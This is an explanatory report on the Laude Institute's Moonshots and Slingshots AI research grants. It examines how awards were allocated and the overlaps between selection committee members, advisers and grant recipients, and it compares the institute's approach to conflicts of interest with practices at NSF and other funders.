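One proposal in five got some money, and about one in sixteen won a seed grant. The unplanned awards slightly more than doubled the cost of the round. *Laude Institute gives two Illinois research teams their (Moon)shots* (San Miguel, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that the committee "chose to recognize and fund" the extra teams. But the institute had asked the committee to choose eight projects, so someone with control of the budget, possibly Konwinski or the board, presumably had to agree to another $2.1 million.

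All the grants were unrestricted, so teams could decide how to spend them. Patterson wrote that the committee passed over Nobel and Turing Award winners when a less famous team had a better idea. The institute has not named the losing teams, so outsiders can't check this. The winning teams do include famous researchers, such as Terence Tao (a Fields medallist), Michael Kremer (a Nobel laureate in economics) and Raj Reddy (a Turing Award winner).

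### Choosing the $10 million labs

The eight seed winners had six months to produce a paper setting out their goal, a benchmark with a prize that others could compete for, an open-source proof of concept, and a proposal for a lab lasting three to five years. Nietzel wrote in Forbes that a selection committee would then choose one project to receive $10 million, but Carnegie Mellon University expected more than one winner.

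The number of Moonshot Labs depended on funding. By May 2026 the institute had guaranteed only one, but it later chose four, which was half of the seed winners and the top of its original range. The Center for Edge Medicine (2026) announced on 5 November 2026 that it was one of the four, chosen after a Demo Day in San Francisco in October.

The new centre grew out of the Berkeley and UCSF health project. Ida Sim, a doctor and researcher at UCSF, leads it. Its software, JupyterHealth, combines data from patients' records and wearable devices. At UCSF, the team is trying out a new way of caring for people with linked heart, kidney and metabolic disease. During the six months, the team also launched an innovation challenge for other groups to propose uses of the software, and this may have been intended to meet the prize requirement.

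It is less clear who made the final choice. The centre thanked the "Moonshots // ONE selection committee" and called Patterson its chair, so the first-round committee probably judged the labs too. But the centre did not list the judges, who may have changed between April and October.

With four labs, Bak-Coleman's total of about $44 million for Moonshots is right. The Berkeley grant brings the institute's announced commitments to about $59 million, roughly twice the total when it had promised only one lab. Konwinski's pledge could cover all of it, though the reported NSF award may pay for part.

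## Have the people who advise or select also received grants?

Yes, many of them have. Eight of the 27 people on the Moonshots selection committee were on teams that won money in the first round. Seven of the institute's 20 research advisers have worked on projects that Slingshots supports, and two advisers help lead the Berkeley lab that received the institute's largest known grant. The institute hasn't published who took part in which decisions, so outsiders can't tell from these overlaps whether anyone steered money to themselves or their friends.

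### The Moonshots committee

The Laude Institute lists the committee and the eight winning teams on its Moonshots page, and five names appear in both lists. Bak-Coleman, who drew attention to the overlap in November 2026, found three more committee members on teams with smaller awards, and a second award for James Zou. Duke University's *Duke Team Receives $100,000 Laude Moonshots Award* confirms that one of the three, Chris Bail, was on a winning team of this kind. For the other smaller awards, Bak-Coleman is the source for the committee members' involvement, and he links each name to a profile on the institute's website. The institute's list of runner-up projects includes one from Stanford and one from Johns Hopkins, which fits his account.

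| Committee member | Team | Award | Source for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michiel Bakker | Harvard and MIT: online deliberation | $250,000 | Laude Institute |
| David Rand | Cornell: trust in online discussion | $250,000 | Laude Institute |
| Erik Brynjolfsson, Diyi Yang | Stanford: how AI is changing jobs | $250,000 | Laude Institute |
| James Zou | Stanford: model of an embryo | $250,000 | Laude Institute |
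| James Zou | Stanford: turning scientific papers into AI agents | $200,000 | Bak-Coleman |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins: AI and democracy | $200,000 | Bak-Coleman |
| Chris Bail | Duke: civility on social media | $100,000 | Duke University |
| Yejin Choi | Stanford | $100,000 | Bak-Coleman |

These eight teams received $1.6 million, or 39% of the money in the round. Committee members were more common on the teams that received larger awards. They were on four of the eight winning teams and two of the four runners-up, but only two of the thirteen honourable mentions.

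The money went to teams, so the members themselves gained less than the amounts in the table. For example, six Duke professors share $100,000. Bakker, Rand, Zou (on the embryo project) and Bail also joined teams that someone else led. But a seed grant also let a team compete for a $10 million lab.

### Did committee members do better than other applicants?

Bak-Coleman reports that eight of thirteen academics on the committee received funding. He reached thirteen by leaving out people he thought unlikely to apply, such as emeritus professors, technology executives and directors of organisations. That is sensible, but it relies on his guesses. The three academics he dropped from his earlier list of sixteen (Hanna Hajishirzi, Isaac Kohane and Ameet Talwalkar) could have applied too. The eight recipients are 62% of his thirteen, 50% of all sixteen academics and 30% of the whole committee.

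All three figures are higher than the 20% of teams that won something, but they aren't directly comparable. The 20% is a share of proposals, most of them from several people, while Bak-Coleman counts individuals. Brynjolfsson and Yang shared one successful proposal, and Zou was on two. Committee members who never applied also shouldn't be counted as either successes or failures.

It would be better to compare these proposals with other proposals. Eight successful proposals included a committee member. If such proposals had succeeded at the general rate of one in five, there would have been 40 of them among the 125. The sixteen academics would then have had to join two or three teams each, with no two on the same team. This is possible but unlikely, so proposals that included a committee member probably did better than average.

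This could have happened without favouritism. The institute picked its judges for their distinction and asked applicants for a track record of impact, so the qualities that earned someone a place on the committee should also have helped their application. But favouritism would produce the same pattern. The institute could help show which explanation is right by publishing how many committee members applied and how many were turned down. The eight successes would look fairly ordinary if two dozen other proposals with a committee member on them had failed, but would need much more explanation if none had. Scores from reviewers with no tie to the applicants would be even more useful.

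### Was there a recusal rule?

The eligibility rules in the institute's call for proposals did not bar committee members from applying. The institute did not mention recusal in the call, its timeline or its announcement of the winners. It may have set a rule in the competition's FAQ or in private instructions to reviewers.

Laude named the committee more than two weeks before abstracts were due and used the abstracts to assign reviewers, so it could easily have kept members from reviewing their own proposals, and it probably did.

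But stepping aside from one's own proposal doesn't remove the conflict. The institute planned only two seed grants for each theme, so a member could help their own team by marking down its rivals. A stricter rule would keep members from judging any theme in which they were competing. That would have been awkward in civic discourse. Both winning teams included a committee member, and the Duke and Johns Hopkins teams won smaller awards for related work. Bakker, Rand, Bail and Hadfield were probably four of the five members who knew the subject best, and without them the committee would have relied on Tino Cuéllar and people from other fields.

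#### How other funders handle it

NSF publishes a list of relationships that can disqualify a reviewer, including a job at the applicant's university, a family or business tie, having been the applicant's PhD supervisor or student, and having written a paper with the applicant in the past four years. Reviewers must declare these ties, and panel members normally leave the room during discussion of any proposal on which they have a conflict. NSF also generally avoids seating applicants on the panel for the same competition. These rules cover NSF's own reviewers and don't automatically apply to a private funder's committee, even if NSF helps to pay for the programme.

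By NSF's standard, the Moonshots committee had many more conflicts than Bak-Coleman counted. Six of the eight winning teams came from universities where a committee member worked. One was the Berkeley and UCSF health team, which later won a $10 million lab. Committee member Adam Yala is an assistant professor of computational precision health at both universities, according to Voio, a company he co-founded. The institute lists the winning team under the same joint programme. Yala was not on the team, and he may have stepped aside when the committee discussed it.

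Some other funders publish simple rules on conflicts of interest. Lacuna Fund's *COI Policy* (2024) bars steering committee members from applying while they serve, and requires them to withdraw from decisions on a call for proposals if their own organisation has applied. Grand Challenges, a family of research competitions linked to the Gates Foundation, asks reviewers to declare conflicts and doesn't assign proposals to reviewers who have them, but it keeps its reviewers' names secret. The Laude Institute named its judges, and Bak-Coleman could not have found the overlap otherwise.

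#### The case for letting judges apply

There is a reasonable case for the institute's approach. It wanted judges who understood the latest AI research as well as medicine, economics or politics. Few people do, and most of them work at the universities that applied. If judging had meant giving up the chance of a $10 million lab, some would have refused to judge, and the institute might have had a weaker committee or weaker proposals.

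Other funders sometimes have applicants judge each other too. In 2013, NSF tried requiring every applicant to one engineering programme to review seven rival proposals. Applicants got a small bonus on their own score if their reviews agreed with other people's, which gave them a reason not to mark rivals down. All the NSF applicants were reviewers and knew the rules in advance, whereas only a few Moonshots applicants were also judges.

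The institute required lead researchers to work in the US or Canada, so it could also have recruited more judges from Europe or Asia. It could have sent committee members' proposals to a separate panel, as the US National Institutes of Health often does when its own reviewers apply. Nineteen of the 27 committee members were not on any team that Bak-Coleman identified as winning money, so a smaller committee might have been enough.

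The institute and the eight members do not appear to have replied publicly to Bak-Coleman. Patterson's remark in April about turning down Nobel and Turing Award winners suggests that fame was not enough to win, but it doesn't address how the committee treated its own members.

### Could industry shape research this way?

Bak-Coleman's larger concern is that technology money determines which research gets done. He objects that a programme of about $44 million, partly funded by taxpayers, went through a committee of technology leaders and scientists, nearly all of whom had previously taken money from technology companies. He also points out that Anthropic is putting $200 million into research in the same area as the workforce reskilling theme.

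His argument about industrial selection builds on earlier academic work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) adds that the effect can grow over time, because the researchers a company picks publish more, get promoted and gain influence over what others study. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a sugar company that supports sincere research on exercise and obesity. The research may be good, but it draws attention away from sugar.

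There is some evidence that people with industry ties also act as gatekeepers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding, jobs or joint work with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% made a link to industry visible to readers. Ties were more common among academic editors (34%) than among authors (21%).

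The study's closest parallel with Moonshots is editors handling papers by their own recent co-authors. This happened with 11% of the papers that editors with industry ties handled, which is only about six papers, and with none of the papers other editors handled. The study counts writing a single paper with a company's employee as a tie, which is a much weaker connection than taking the company's money. It also found that industry ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and rarer in research on how platforms behave, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove industry funding caused the difference.

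It is also unclear how well the theory fits the Laude Institute. Konwinski made his fortune from AI companies, but the institute is not an AI company, and it funds some work that the industry might not welcome. The Stanford jobs project, for example, could find that AI is harming workers.

The overlap between committee members and grantees is a separate problem from industrial selection. If members favoured their own teams, the main beneficiaries were university researchers, and only one of the eight, Bakker, also works for a technology company on Bak-Coleman's list. Even a perfect recusal policy would not address the concern about industry, because the institute would still have chosen the themes and the judges. An outside body could help by setting some of the themes or appointing some of the committee.

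### Advisers and staff in Slingshots

In the first two Slingshots batches, 12 of the 29 projects had at least one of the institute's research advisers on the team. The first batch had seven such projects out of 15, and the second had five out of 14.

| Adviser | Slingshots projects |
|---|---|
| Ludwig Schmidt | 4 |
| Matei Zaharia | 4 |
| Ion Stoica | 2 |
| Yejin Choi | 1 |
| Trevor Darrell | 1 |
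| Alex Dimakis | 1 |
| John Hennessy | 1 |

The projects add up to 14 because some teams included two advisers. Choi has the most roles of anyone outside the staff. She advises the institute, helped choose the Moonshots winners, and was on teams that received support from both programmes. Yang was on three Slingshots teams, the Moonshots committee and a winning team, though she is not an adviser.

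This overlap matters because the institute credits its advisers with helping to run Slingshots. If they recommend projects, they may be recommending their own or their students'. That would not necessarily be bad, since professors often put their names on their PhD students' work, and a professor's recommendation is a quick way to find good students. But a researcher who doesn't know any of the advisers may find it harder to get noticed. Without the size of each grant, it is impossible to tell how much the advisers' teams gained.

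Staff were on three of the 29 teams. Shaw worked on all three, Konwinski on two and Marten on two. One of these projects, the testing framework Harbor, lists no institution except the Laude Institute. There is nothing wrong with a research institute building its own software, but calling an in-house project a Slingshot makes the programme look slightly more generous to outsiders than it is.

Some of this work has led to further support. The Laude Institute's *Slingshots // THREE* announces 13 more projects, including one that follows on from Hennessy's project on AI's energy efficiency and another that extends Terminal-Bench.

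### The Berkeley lab

The Berkeley grant is probably the most serious overlap, because it is large and there was no known competition for it. At $15 million, it is more than nine times what the Moonshots committee members' teams won in the first round. Two of the lab's four named leaders, Stoica and Zaharia, advise the institute and are old business partners of Konwinski.

Six of the 29 Slingshots projects include at least one of the lab's four named leaders. One of the six also lists Databricks as an affiliation, so the institute is supporting work that involves a company its founder helped start.

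A private donor is free to support people he knows and trusts. But the institute calls itself "meritocratic", and that would be easier to believe about this grant if independent experts were known to have compared the lab with a few alternatives. They may have done so privately.

### Investments by Laude Ventures

Laude Ventures, Konwinski's venture capital firm, has invested in at least three companies with ties to the institute's advisers or judges:

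- **Voio** is developing AI software for radiologists. Yala, Darrell and the radiologist Maggie Chung founded it. In November 2025, while the Moonshots competition was under way, it announced $8.6 million from Laude Ventures and another firm, The House Fund.
- **LMArena** ranks AI models by asking users to vote on their answers. Stoica is a co-founder, as Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, note. Laude Ventures was one of several investors in a $150 million round that LMArena announced in 2026.
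- **Tensormesh** makes AI models cheaper to run by avoiding repeated computation. Laude Ventures led its $4.5 million seed round, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Stoica is an adviser to the company, according to Tensormesh.

These investments give some of the institute's leaders a financial interest in companies founded or run by people who judge for it or receive its money. Konwinski's firm owns part of a company that Stoica co-founded, and the institute funds Stoica's lab. Given the timing, the firm's first fund, in which Patterson and Dean invested, probably bought the Voio shares. If so, they indirectly own a small part of a company that a fellow committee member runs.

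It would be more worrying if Laude Ventures used what institute staff learned from a grant to get an early stake in the resulting company. None of these three investments did that, since none of the companies grew out of a winning Moonshots project or a project in the first two Slingshots batches. At least one other case suggests the opposite. RadixArk's founders built it around SGLang, software for running AI models that was in the first Slingshots batch, but Laude Ventures was not among the 11 firms the company named in its $100 million seed round.
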